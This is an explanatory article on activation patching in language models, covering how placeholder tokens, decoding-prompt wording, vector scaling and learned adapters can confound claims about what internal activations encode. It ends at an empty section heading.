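# How placeholder tokens and prompt design confound activation patching

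## What activation patching does, and what surrounds the activation under study

Activation patching is a technique for studying what happens inside a neural network, most often a large language model. A researcher runs the model on one text, saves some of the numbers the model computes along the way, inserts them into a run on another text, and measures how the output changes. Some authors call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour through its internal computations. Researchers use it to locate the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, such as recalling the city in which a landmark stands. More recently, they have also used it to decode internal states by inserting a state into a prompt written to make a model explain in words what the state means.

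Both uses involve more than the internal state. The experimenter also chooses a second text, a place in that text, a comparison, and often a placeholder character for the state to replace. The software may add a special first token or padding. Together these make up the experiment's scaffold, which is everything other than the activation or mechanism under study. If a different scaffold would have given a different result, it is hard to tell whether the experiment measured the model's internal state or the setup.

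### Tokens, layers and attention

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text differently. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for patching experiments. Each token occupies one position. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises step by step. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation. The series of activations at one position, from the bottom layer to the top, is the residual stream.

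Each layer adds to the vector and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give an update rule that amounts to this:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes each position separately. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions.

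At every layer, attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from each position's activation. To update position 9, for example, it compares the query at position 9 with the keys at positions 1 to 9, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values at those positions in proportion to their weights. The architecture blocks attention to later tokens, so positions 10 and beyond do not affect the update. An earlier token therefore affects a later one only through its keys and values. Text-generation software usually stores these to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

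The output after a patch depends on both the inserted vector and the text around it. If a researcher replaces the activation at position 5 after layer 10 of a 32-layer model, the keys and values at that position come from the inserted vector from layer 11 upwards. In layers 1 to 10 they still come from the original token, and later tokens can still attend to them. The other positions also keep their own keys and values, including the first position, which often receives much of the attention regardless of its content (an attention sink).

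### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure with a pair of landmarks:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records its output, "Rome".
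3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher replaces one of its activations with the saved one from the clean run.

If "Paris" appears in the patched run but not in the corrupted run, the replaced activation matters for producing the answer. Lincroft and colleagues inserted the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the same layer of a Colosseum prompt, which changed the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". Researchers repeat the patched run for many layers, positions and components to map where the relevant information is. This requires the two texts to align token by token, so Zhang and Nanda swap in landmarks with the same number of tokens.

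Denoising copies a clean state into a corrupted run, as in this example. The source prompt (the Eiffel Tower) supplies the activation, and the target prompt (the Colosseum) receives it. Noising instead copies a state from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, and the researcher checks whether this disrupts the model's behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

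Denoising and noising can lead to different conclusions about whether a component matters. For example, two components, A and B, might both feed a third. If the third works only when both A and B are intact, restoring A alone (denoising) has no effect, while corrupting A alone (noising) breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A does no harm because B is still intact.

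### Measuring the effect

Few patches switch an answer cleanly, so researchers put the effect on a scale. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The logit difference here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect compares this difference across the three runs:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

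If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Here, an effect of 0.5 is enough to reverse the model's preference. "Rome" was about 7.4 times as probable as "Paris" in the corrupted run, but "Paris" is about 2.7 times as probable as "Rome" in the patched run.

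The number can also fall outside the range 0 to 1. Barez and colleagues warn that the denominator can come close to zero. With a clean value of 1, a corrupted value of 0.9 and a patched value of 1.2, the formula gives 3, although patching raised the value by only 0.3.

The logit difference can also rise either because the right answer's score goes up or because the wrong answer's score goes down. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that merely damages the model tends to lower the wrong answer's score, which was high in the corrupted run. Suppose the corrupted run scores "Paris" at 10 and "Rome" at 12, and a disruptive patch lowers both to 8. The logit difference rises from −2 to 0, a normalised effect of 0.33, even though the score for "Paris" has fallen. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust logit difference more than the alternatives, but they advise also checking the individual scores.

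The measured effect also depends on the direction of patching. In the example, denoising raised the difference by 3, from −2 to 1. Noising the same activation might lower it by only 1, from 4 to 3. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how much the component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model. Here the term is −2 because other components largely make up for the loss on the clean text. Such interactions can occur at every component of a transformer because the residual stream always carries information around whatever the researcher patches.

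### Decoding an activation into words

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) turned patching into a general method for translating activations into text. Its notation lists the choices that such an experiment requires. The tuple (S, i, M, ℓ) identifies the activation by its source prompt, position in that prompt, model and layer. The tuple (T, i\*, f, M\*, ℓ\*) describes where the activation goes: the target prompt, the position in that prompt, a function that may transform the vector on the way, the model that runs the target prompt, and the layer at which the vector enters.

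One experiment tested whether the activation for a subject, such as "United States", contains enough information to name its largest city. The researchers took the activation at "States" and inserted it at the "x" in the target prompt "The largest city in x". The "x" is a placeholder token that serves only as a position for the activation. They counted the answer as correct if the next 20 generated tokens included "New York City".

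| Symbol | In the example | Scaffold? |
|---|---|---|
| S | a sentence that mentions the United States | partly: the words around the name |
| i | the position of "States" | partly: other positions may also hold information about the country |
| M | GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters | no, this is the model under study |
| ℓ | a layer of GPT-J | no, it identifies the activation |
| T | "The largest city in x" | yes |
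| i\* | the position of "x" | yes |
| f | identity: the vector goes in unchanged | yes |
| M\* | GPT-J again | yes, in its role as decoder |
| ℓ\* | any layer; one success was enough | yes |

The entries marked "partly" depend on the claim. If the claim is only about this one vector, S and i just specify which vector it is. If the claim is that GPT-J represents the United States in a certain way at layer ℓ, the rest of the sentence becomes scaffold, and the result should hold when the sentence changes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues sampled five passages per subject for their test. Their scoring was generous in another way, as the last row shows, because an answer counted if any target layer produced it.

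The landmark experiment fits the same notation, with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as S, "The Colosseum is in" as T, and the identity as f. The source and target use the same model and the same layer. An older decoding method, the logit lens, sends the activation straight to the last layer and converts it into token scores. No attention follows, so the wording of T makes no difference. The scaffold influences the output through the layers that run after the patch, and those same layers let newer methods produce whole sentences.

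### From a changed output to a claim about the activation

Patching studies of both kinds rely on a short argument, usually left unstated:

1. Observation: with the activation in place, the output moved towards the source behaviour, or the generated text named some property P.
2. Exclusion: nothing else in the setup supplied that movement, or that P.
3. Conclusion: the activation carries the relevant information, or carries P.

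An activation patching experiment shows how the output behaves, subject to the quirks of the metric. We have to assume that nothing other than the patched activation explains the result, and nearly all problems with a scaffold are failures of this assumption. In the largest-city example, the phrase "The largest city in" could by itself make "New York" a likely continuation. The keys and values of "x" in the early layers could also affect the generated text (placeholder contamination), or the decoding model could draw on its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this last possibility for verbalizers, the models that turn inserted activations into words. Its experiments train the model under study, but not the verbalizer, on new facts, so that a correct answer cannot come from the verbalizer's own memory.

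Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should write such assumptions down. For activation patching they list three: that the components under study account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. They write that "Validation is not identification", meaning that a large patching effect shows that something changed, but showing why takes a further argument. In a small, hand-picked sample of ten interpretability papers, they found none with a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A follow-up on 30 papers, with two coders, relied mainly on titles and abstracts, so it is weak evidence of what the main texts contain.

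Even when exclusion holds, a correct answer does not show that the activation stored all the information in that answer, because, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues note, the computation after the patch can add some. They claim only that the answer can be recovered from the activation by means of that computation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar distinction for localisation. If an intervention changes how often a model refuses to answer, that supports the claim that intervening at that place changes refusal under the conditions tested, but it does not establish that the place is *the* refusal mechanism.

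### Testing for a confound

A researcher can test the exclusion premise directly by holding the activation's content fixed, varying the scaffold, and checking whether the conclusion changes. In the largest-city example, this means keeping the vector from "States" and replacing "x" with "?", rewording the question, or putting other text in front of it. If the decoded city stays the same, those choices did not determine the answer, but a change means the scaffold contributed something. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a prompt that shows the model a few random tokens, each repeated, so that it will repeat the patched one. They tried five random sets of tokens and got stable results on LLaMA2, particularly in the upper layers.

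A stable answer alone doesn't show that the activation produced it, since a scaffold that always supplies "New York" would also give a stable answer. The reverse control, which keeps the scaffold and inserts an unrelated activation, detects this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends patching unrelated states as a control, along with testing on families of prompts not used to find the result.

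Barez and colleagues propose a measure of stability across paraphrases of one input: 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the patching effects to the mean of their squares. Identical non-zero effects give 1, while effects of 0.5 and −0.5 give 0. Effects of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give about 0.81, which is a high score, but a researcher who counts a component as important only above 0.4 would keep it on two of those paraphrases and drop it on the third. It therefore helps to check whether the conclusion holds on each paraphrase, as well as computing the score. Paraphrasing the input is also a looser test than the one above, because new wording changes the model's activations along with the scaffold.

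A conclusion that changes with the scaffold is not always a mistake, either. The model may really compute differently in the new setting. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early and much-examined language model, on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should supply "Mary". Certain attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) copy the right name to the output. With those heads working, noising another head, number 10 in layer 10's neighbouring backup group, 

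has about the same effect as it does with them disabled. Head 2 of layer 10 behaves otherwise: its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 once the researchers disable the name-copying heads. Both figures for head 2 are correct, and together they show that it acts as a backup. For this reason the paper treats interaction terms as a diagnostic and not as noise to remove.

It takes further experiments to tell whether the changed number is an artifact or reflects a real difference in computation. If the answer persists when the inserted activation is unrelated to the question, the scaffold supplied it. If disabling a particular group of heads makes a component's effect appear or disappear, as with head 2, that dependence is a property of the model.

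## Placeholder tokens in prompts that decode an activation

When a researcher inserts an activation at a placeholder such as "x", the patch does not change the placeholder's states in the lower layers. The decoded answer may then describe the "x" instead of the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination.

### How the placeholder gets into the answer

Their examples come from an experiment on how Vicuna 13B, a chat model with 40 layers, pieces together names that span several tokens. The source prompt is a name such as "Paris Hilton", and the activation comes from its last token. The target prompt lists three names with descriptions, beginning "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ends with "x". If the patch works, the model continues the list with a description of the inserted name. The researchers took the activation from each of the first ten layers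 in turn and inserted it at the same layer of the target run. At layer 7, this happens:

1. The model processes the target prompt up to "x". At that position, layers 1 to 7 compute their keys and values from an ordinary letter x.
2. After layer 7, the researchers replace the state at that position with the "Paris Hilton" activation. Layers 8 to 40 compute their keys and values from the new state.
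3. The top layer at the same position produces the first new token, which is a colon.
4. The colon becomes the next input and passes through all 40 layers. When it attends to the patched position, it finds "x" in layers 1 to 7 and "Paris Hilton" in layers 8 to 40.
5. Every later token goes through step 4 as well. It also attends to the tokens generated before it, which have already absorbed information about "x".

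The model answered "Placeholder for a variable or concept", a reasonable description of an "x" at the end of a list. A patch after layer ℓ\* leaves the placeholder's keys and values unchanged in ℓ\* layers, so the model is exposed to the placeholder in more layers with each row of the table below. The table shortens the answers for three names and puts exact words in quotation marks.

| Layer | "Paris Hilton" | "James Bond" | "Dwayne Johnson" |
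|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a type of pasta | a unit of measurement | the company Johnson & Johnson |
| 2 | Hilton Hotels | the fictional spy | the company Johnson & Johnson |
| 3–4 | a hotel company | the fictional spy | the actor and wrestler |
| 5–6 | "Socialite and television personality" | the fictional spy | the actor and wrestler |
| 7 | "Placeholder for a variable or concept" | the fictional spy | "Abbreviation for the United States" |
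| 8–9 | a variable | the fictional spy | a variable |
| 10 | "x is a placeholder" | "Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series" | a variable |

The first rows show the activation gaining context. At layer 1, the activation for "Paris Hilton" holds little information beyond the last token, "ton", which the model completes into the name of a pasta.

### Telling contamination from a lost name

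A reader of the first column could wrongly conclude that Vicuna has assembled "Paris Hilton" by layer 5 and loses the name at layer 7. The averages could lead to the same mistake, because across 400 names, half popular and half rare, the generated descriptions grow more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly become less similar.

This experiment is inconclusive because the source and target layers change together. Moving the patch from layer 6 to layer 7 takes the activation from one layer higher and also leaves "x" exposed for one more layer. The last James Bond answer favours contamination because it describes a variable but still mentions the film series. Nothing else in the target prompt concerns Bond, so the inserted activation must still have carried the name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also label "Abbreviation for the United States" as contamination, but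 the evidence there is weaker because the answer mentions neither a variable nor a placeholder.

A better test varies the source layer and the target layer separately. If the layer-7 activation produces the socialite when inserted at layer 1, the name was already in that activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues varied the layers this way with GPT-J and prompts such as "The largest city in x". Success was highest when both layers were in the early to middle range and lower at late target layers. They attribute the drop to the placeholder, since they scored the next 20 tokens, not just the first.

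However, late insertion also leaves fewer layers to process the vector, which matters even without contamination. In a further experiment, the researchers patched activations from a smaller model into a larger one of the same family and predicted only the next token. Inserting at an early layer of the larger model again worked best. Contamination cannot explain this result, because it does not affect a one-token readout.

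The placeholder "x" does not affect the first new token because the model computes that token at the placeholder's own position. Above the patch, everything at that position derives from the inserted vector and the text before the placeholder. Attention at layer 8 reads only layer 8's keys and values, so it never reads the ones that "x" left in layers 1 to 7. The next token in the sequence is the first to read them.

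Contamination can be avoided this way only if the placeholder is the last token of the prompt. In "The meaning of x is", the word "is" attends to "x" in the lower layers before the model has generated anything. This may be why *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), an interactive introduction to Patchscopes, recommends late target positions as a rule of thumb against contamination.

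Reading out a single token also requires a prompt whose first generated token is informative. In the "Paris Hilton" case, that token is a colon, which is uncontaminated but uninformative. The prompt that makes a model repeat the patched token is more suitable. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used it to predict a model's next token from its intermediate activations. From layer 10 upwards, it outperformed the logit lens and a trained alternative in all four models they tested.

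For longer answers, a researcher could separate the two explanations by blocking attention from later tokens to the placeholder in the layers below the patch. This would stop the contamination but not any failure caused by having too few layers left after the patch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest patching several layers or several tokens at once as another remedy. Overwriting the placeholder at every layer up to ℓ\* would prevent later tokens from attending to its original content.

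Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate contamination, so the examples don't show how common it is. Vicuna decoded "Queen Victoria" correctly up to layer 10, with the same "x" in the same prompt. Their examples from Pythia 12B, another language model, include four names decoded up to layer 10 without an answer about variables. But the only name in both sets is "Will Smith", and its rows stop at layer 3 or earlier, so the examples don't show that Pythia is less susceptible. They left it to later work to measure the effect, test whether a different placeholder reduces it, and explain why some models might be more prone to it.

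### Which token stands in, and how many

The letter "x" is a risky placeholder because a language model has seen many texts where "x" is a variable, and it may describe that meaning instead of the patched activation. People naturally choose "x" because it stands for an unknown, but a token without a meaning of its own should reduce this risk.

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) uses a reserved token as its placeholder, an entry in the Llama vocabulary that ordinary text does not use. The paper adapts the prompt from SelfIE ("self-interpretation of embeddings"), a decoding method introduced by Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024). The adapted prompt asks for the meaning of the placeholder, which is in quotation marks, and starts the model's reply with `The meaning of [placeholder] is "` for the model to continue. The researchers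 chose a reserved token to keep any meaning of the placeholder out of the answer, but they point out that their setup did not need this precaution. They insert the vector at the embedding layer, before the first attention layer, so no layer processes the reserved token. Their results therefore do not show whether such a token would reduce contamination when the vector is inserted at a later layer.

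*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prompt for its SelfIE baseline. The prompt asks what a word means and then starts the answer by repeating the word, and the vector replaces the word both times. If the vector were inserted at a later layer, a prompt like this would be especially prone to confounding by the placeholder, because the rest of the question and the start of the reply come after the first placeholder.

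A prompt can also contain several placeholders, each for a different vector. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, decode "soft prompts", sequences of trained vectors that researchers put in front of a text to make a model perform a task. Soft prompts have no wording, so it is hard to tell what they make the model do. The method, InSPEcT, runs the model on a soft prompt of n vectors, takes all n activations at one layer, and inserts them at n copies of "x" in the decoding prompt. Descriptions of unrelated tasks precede the copies to show the model what format to use.

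Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors and got better task descriptions from the longer ones. They suspect that a longer prompt packs fewer features into each vector. The extra placeholders also gave later tokens more positions to attend to, which could have helped as well. Because the number of placeholders always matched the length of the soft prompt, the experiment cannot show how adding placeholders would affect the descriptions of the same soft prompt.

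They also removed the task descriptions or replaced them with the nonsense text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". In one example, the source was a 14-vector soft prompt for sorting news into world, sports, business and technology. With no task description and insertion at layer 13, the answer contained all four categories, along with others such as fashion and gaming. Later tokens could attend to thirteen layers of placeholder states, yet the answer did not discuss variables. This is a single published example, but it shows that exposure to placeholder states does not always contaminate the answer.

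When a name has several tokens, the number of placeholders changes what the experiment tests. Inserting only the activation of the last token in "Paris Hilton" tests how much of the name has reached that position. Inserting the activations of all its tokens would give the decoder more information, but a correct answer would no longer show that any one of them contained the whole name.

### Where the vector enters, and what it replaces

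Inserting the activation at the embedding layer removes placeholder contamination completely, because no layer computes keys or values from the placeholder. The disadvantage is that the first layer, which normally receives token embeddings, now receives a vector from a later layer, such as layer 19, that the model has already transformed many times.

The mismatch seems to matter less in practice than one might expect. Li and colleagues note that the original SelfIE inserts at the third layer. They found, in line with earlier work, that the first few layers work about equally well, so they inserted everything at the embedding layer. They give no figures for this comparison.

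Hussein and colleagues recommend starting with the same layer for source and target, and using an earlier target layer when the answer should be open-ended text. In their demonstration with "Diana, Princess of Wales", they take the last token's activation from each of 40 layers and insert it at the first layer. Because the target layer is fixed, the exposure of "x" is the same for every source layer, so it cannot make a name seem to disappear in higher layers. Across their examples, the model usually resolves a name below layer 20.

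The methods described so far all replace the placeholder's state. A researcher could instead add the vector to it:

replacing: new state = v

adding: new state = state of "x" + v

Adding v to the placeholder's state, instead of replacing that state, leaves part of the placeholder in the patched layer and every layer above it. The placeholder can then influence even the first new token, even when the patch is applied at the embedding layer. The strength of this influence depends on the relative lengths of the two vectors. If v is ten times as long as the state of "x", the sum points almost in the direction of v, but if they are equally long, the placeholder contributes half. None of the experiments above compares addition with replacement, so they don't show how much this affects decoded answers.

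### The scale of the inserted vector

Rescaling an inserted vector can completely change the decoded answer, even though the vector's direction stays the same. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a short vector is soon outweighed. A very long vector hardly changes as it passes through the layers, so the model can do little with it.

Pepper and colleagues give an example with a feature of Llama 3.1 8B that responds to code for handling events, such as a click on a button. A feature here is a direction in activation space found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many such directions, each responding to particular kinds of text. Plain SelfIE gave a fluent description of the feature at each of three scales. It described a small hill or mound of earth at scale 1, a device that detects and reports events at scale 2, and a formal meeting at scale 3. The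 researchers then had the model write short texts that fitted each description, and found that 0%, 17% and 3% of them, respectively, activated the feature. Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example by hand, but they cite earlier work by Kharlapenko and colleagues, which found that most vectors decode accurately only within a narrow range of scales, and that the range differs from vector to vector.

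Researchers often deal with this by trying several scales and keeping the best answer. Li and colleagues tried multiples of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 for each vector and describe the resulting score as an upper bound for SelfIE. Even so, SelfIE's descriptions of held-out features scored 40 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions, while copying the description of the most similar known feature scored 58.5. A researcher using SelfIE on an unknown activation would probably score below 40, because they would have no reference description to help them choose the best answer.

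In *Superscopes*, Jacobi and Niv (2025) decode the outputs of single MLPs as well as whole activations. MLP outputs inserted unchanged almost never gave a meaningful answer. Jacobi and Niv suspect that the features in them are too weak, so their method multiplies the vector by a factor α of up to 15. For an MLP output at layer 5 in "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the answer was "Chemical Compound" at α = 3, "Rock band" at α = 9 and "Band from California" at α = 12.

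Scaling the activation can also change the layer at which the model seems to resolve a name. For "Alexander the Great", the unscaled activation produced "Barack Obama" at layers 4 and 5 and the Greek king only at layer 6. With α = 3, the king appeared at layer 4. A claim that the model resolves this name at layer 6 would therefore depend on using α = 1.

Jacobi and Niv's overall comparison with Patchscopes is less convincing. They count an answer as a success if it exceeds a threshold of textual similarity, and they find many more successes for amplified MLP outputs over layers 1 to 7. But their method had at least six attempts for each vector, one per value of α, while Patchscopes had only one. More attempts produce more successes even if the extra answers vary at random. A fair control would give unscaled patching the same number of attempts, for example by rewording the target prompt or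 sampling several answers.

Pepper and colleagues guard against part of this problem. They give every method, including the baselines, six candidate descriptions per feature. They choose the best candidate in one round of scoring and report its score from a second round with fresh random samples, so that luck in the first round does not inflate the reported score.

### Learning a better placeholder

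Pepper and colleagues go on to train the transformation that a vector undergoes before insertion, while leaving the language model unchanged. They call the trained transformation an adapter. The simplest useful version has one number α and one vector b, which are the same for every activation h:

inserted vector = αh + b

For Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter has 4,097 trained parameters, which are the scale α and the 4,096 entries of b. It learns them from pairs of a vector h and a correct description. The adapter's output, αh + b, replaces the placeholder's embedding. This is the same as adding αh to a placeholder whose embedding is b, so the adapter in effect learns both a scale and a placeholder.

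The placeholder matters far more than the scale. Pepper and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the correct descriptions of held-out features, using a loss where lower is better. With no transformation, the loss was 4.83. Training only the scale lowered it to 4.54, and adding b lowered it to 1.79. Their best adapter, with about half a million parameters, reached 1.62, so b alone accounts for roughly 85% of the total gain. Part of that gain is stylistic, because the loss is also lower for answers worded like the training descriptions.

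The adapter also makes the answers more accurate. In one test, the vectors came from prompts that read "Tell me about" and then named one of about 50,000 topics, and the average over all topics was subtracted from each vector. Both methods were tried at six scales. Plain SelfIE identified the right topic for 1.3% of held-out vectors, while the adapter with 4,097 parameters identified it for 79.4%. So few parameters cannot store thousands of topics, and they are the same for every vector, so the information that singles out a topic must come from the vector. That information was also present when plain SelfIE failed, so a failed decoding is poor evidence that an activation lacks some information, at least until the researcher has tried other scales and placeholders.

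However, the learned placeholder has content of its own. Pepper and colleagues inserted a vector of zeros, which leaves only b. With an adapter trained on the topics, the output was "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". With one trained on descriptions of features, the output was that the assistant was providing a list of options. Both outputs are specific and fluent, but neither describes any activation. Insertion at the embedding layer removes the contamination from "x", but the adapter adds a default answer from its training data.

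Scale determines how far the activation overrides this default. To make b's influence visible, the researchers trained an adapter on feature descriptions written in all capitals, then decoded 1,000 features at six scales. The last column of the table shows the answer for the event-handling feature from the earlier example.

| Scale | Answers in capitals | Hit rate | Answer for the event-handling feature |
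|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% | the assistant explains a new concept |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% | the assistant explains how to process input |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% | event handling in programming |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% | event handling in programming |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% | a function called when something happens |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% | the preposition "on" or "at" |

At low scales b dominates, and the answers follow the training format but are generic. At the highest scale the capitals have almost disappeared, and accuracy has also fallen. The answers are best at middle scales, where the placeholder and the activation both contribute.

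The best scale also depends on what the description is for. With two adapters for Llama 3.3 70B, Pepper and colleagues looked for features where two tests disagreed most about the best description. One feature was decoded as "Technical code documentation and explanatory text" at scale 0.5, and as a variable in CMake, a tool for building software, at scale 2.1. The first description scored 0.86 out of 1 for recognising texts that activate the feature, but none of the texts written to fit it activated the feature. The second scored 0 for recognition, but every text written to fit it activated the feature. These are extreme cases, but they show that a single decoded phrase can mislead readers about what a direction responds to.

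Adapters also generalize to ordinary activations. Pepper and colleagues decoded activations at every layer and token for 500 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, when asked for the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*, the model answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. With the adapter trained on topics, the intermediate name appeared at least once for 455 questions, compared with 282 for plain SelfIE. With an adapter trained on feature descriptions, it appeared for 332. That adapter often only named the current token, as many of its training descriptions do.

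These totals are generous, since each question had about 6,400 chances to produce the name (ten samples at each of 20 positions in 32 layers). On questions where both methods produced the name, it appeared in 4.3% of the answers with the topic adapter and 0.4% without. Some hits could also come from the decoding model's own associations, because an activation that encodes only *The Republic* may lead it to write "Plato".

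## How much of a decoded answer comes from the decoding prompt

A decoded answer can draw on the inserted activation, the wording of the target prompt, and the verbalizer's existing knowledge. In the largest-city example, the activation from "States" may identify only the country. The request for a city would then come from the prompt, and the answer "New York" from the verbalizer's knowledge.

A researcher can easily vary the activation or the prompt's wording while holding the rest fixed. It is harder to isolate the effect of facts stored in the verbalizer's weights, because the verbalizer is usually a second copy of the model under study and stores the same facts.

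### When the activation and the verbalizer disagree

In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested cases where the source text contradicts the model's usual associations. Their source prompt was "Here is a purple broccoli". They took the activation at "broccoli", where the model could already attend to "purple", and inserted it at the "x" in "The color of x is green or purple?" The model output "green".

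For a systematic test, they collected 1,146 nouns and found the two colours that occur most often with each noun in a large sample of web text. They then asked each model about each noun without patching, once with the more common colour first and once with it second, because language models tend to favour the first option. If the model chose the more common colour both times, the noun went into the biased set. All other nouns went into the unbiased set. The biased set had 166 nouns for Llama 2 7B, 344 for Llama 3.2 1B, 483 for Llama 3 8B and 516 for Qwen3 4B.

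In the patching test, the source prompt always named the less common colour. The score was the share of answers that also named that colour, averaged over both orders of the options. All four models scored lower on the biased set, with an average loss of 18.84% and a range of 11.84% to 28.47%.

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers sorted the nouns. The unbiased set includes nouns for which the model prefers the less common colour, which is the right answer, and nouns for which it always picks the first option, which is right in one of the two orders. Without patching, the biased set would therefore score 0%, and the unbiased set would score at least 50% as long as the model always names one of the two colours.

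The scores on the biased set are more informative. They were 37% for Llama 2, 39% for Llama 3.2, 23% for Llama 3 and 48% for Qwen3. A model that always chose the first option, whatever the activation, would score 50%. Lower scores suggest that "broccoli" reached the verbalizer and shifted some answers towards its usual colour, although answers that name neither colour also lower the score.

Calling these answers unfaithful assumes that the activation held the colour. Gong and colleagues chose the layer to patch partly by how strongly the logit lens favoured the stated colour over the usual one. They averaged that measure over the whole dataset, so it does not show that the activation held the colour for any particular noun.

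The wording of the target prompt also changed the scores. Replacing the question with a few example sentences, so that the model had to name a colour without seeing two options, lowered Llama 2's score from 37% to 5%. Much of the original score therefore depended on the prompt including the right answer as one of two choices. Adding the instruction "Answer strictly from the given data, avoid any external reasoning" raised Llama 3.2's colour score from 39% to 63%, but lowered Qwen3's score on a similar test about gender from 35% to 2%.

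### Subtracting the verbalizer's preference

Gong and colleagues propose a correction that compares the patched run with a contrast run. The contrast prompt contains the actual word in place of "x", as in "The color of broccoli is green or purple?", and involves no patching. Its logits show which colour the model prefers by itself. At each step of generating the answer, the method computes:

corrected logits = (1 + α) × patched logits − α × contrast logits

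The number α sets the strength of the correction. With invented logits and α = 1, it works like this:

| Run | Green | Purple | Purple minus green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Contrast | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Corrected | 2 × 5 − 6 = 4 | 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 | 2 |

If these are the only two options, the probability of "purple" rises from 27% to 88%.

To see why this works, split the difference in the patched run into two parts: the model's usual preference, which is −4, and the evidence from the activation, which is +3. The contrast run contains only the preference. The corrected difference is then

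(1 + α) × (preference + evidence) − α × preference = preference + (1 + α) × evidence

The method leaves the preference at its original strength and amplifies the evidence. With α = 1, this gives −4 + 2 × 3 = 2, as in the table. "Purple" wins for any α above 1/3.

The derivation assumes that the preference is equally strong in both runs. This may be false because the contrast run contains the word "broccoli", while the patched run contains only a vector that may convey broccoli weakly or not at all. Suppose the vector conveys nothing, and the patched run scores both colours at 3. With the same contrast run, the corrected logits are 2 × 3 − 6 = 0 for green and 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 for purple. Subtracting the preference for green therefore makes the model give the "right" answer, purple, with a probability of 98%, even though the vector carried no information.

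The same can happen with a vector that conveys the noun but not the colour. If the patched run retains a fraction k of the usual preference and there is no evidence about the colour, the corrected difference is

preference × (k − α × (1 − k))

With α = 1, this reverses the model's preference whenever k is below one half. Gong and colleagues tried values of α from 0.4 to 4. At α = 4, the preference reverses whenever the patched run retains less than 80% of it.

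Their experiments do not control for this. On the biased set, the right answer is always the option that the model does not prefer, so a method that simply opposed the model's preference would score 100% without using the activation. The researchers report no test with an uninformative activation, or with a source such as "Here is a green broccoli", where the right answer matches the preference. With the broccoli source, an activation that carried evidence for green would still produce "green" after the correction, but an uninformative one would produce "purple".

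Some of their results are still hard to explain by subtraction alone. In the test with example sentences and no listed options, the more stable version of the correction raised the colour scores from 5–18% to 48–70%. Lowering the score for "green" would not by itself single out "purple" among the other colours. Because "purple" is the second most common colour for that noun, the contrast run should also give it some weight, so the subtraction should lower it relative to colours that rarely occur with the noun. The activation therefore probably supplied the colour in many of these cases. This argument does not apply to the gender and age tests, which have only two possible answers.

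The researcher could avoid the problem with a different contrast run, inserting the activation from "Here is a broccoli" in the same way so that both runs convey the noun equally weakly. If neither vector carried information about the colour, the two sets of logits would be about equal, and the correction would leave the answer unchanged.

### Answering from the source text alone

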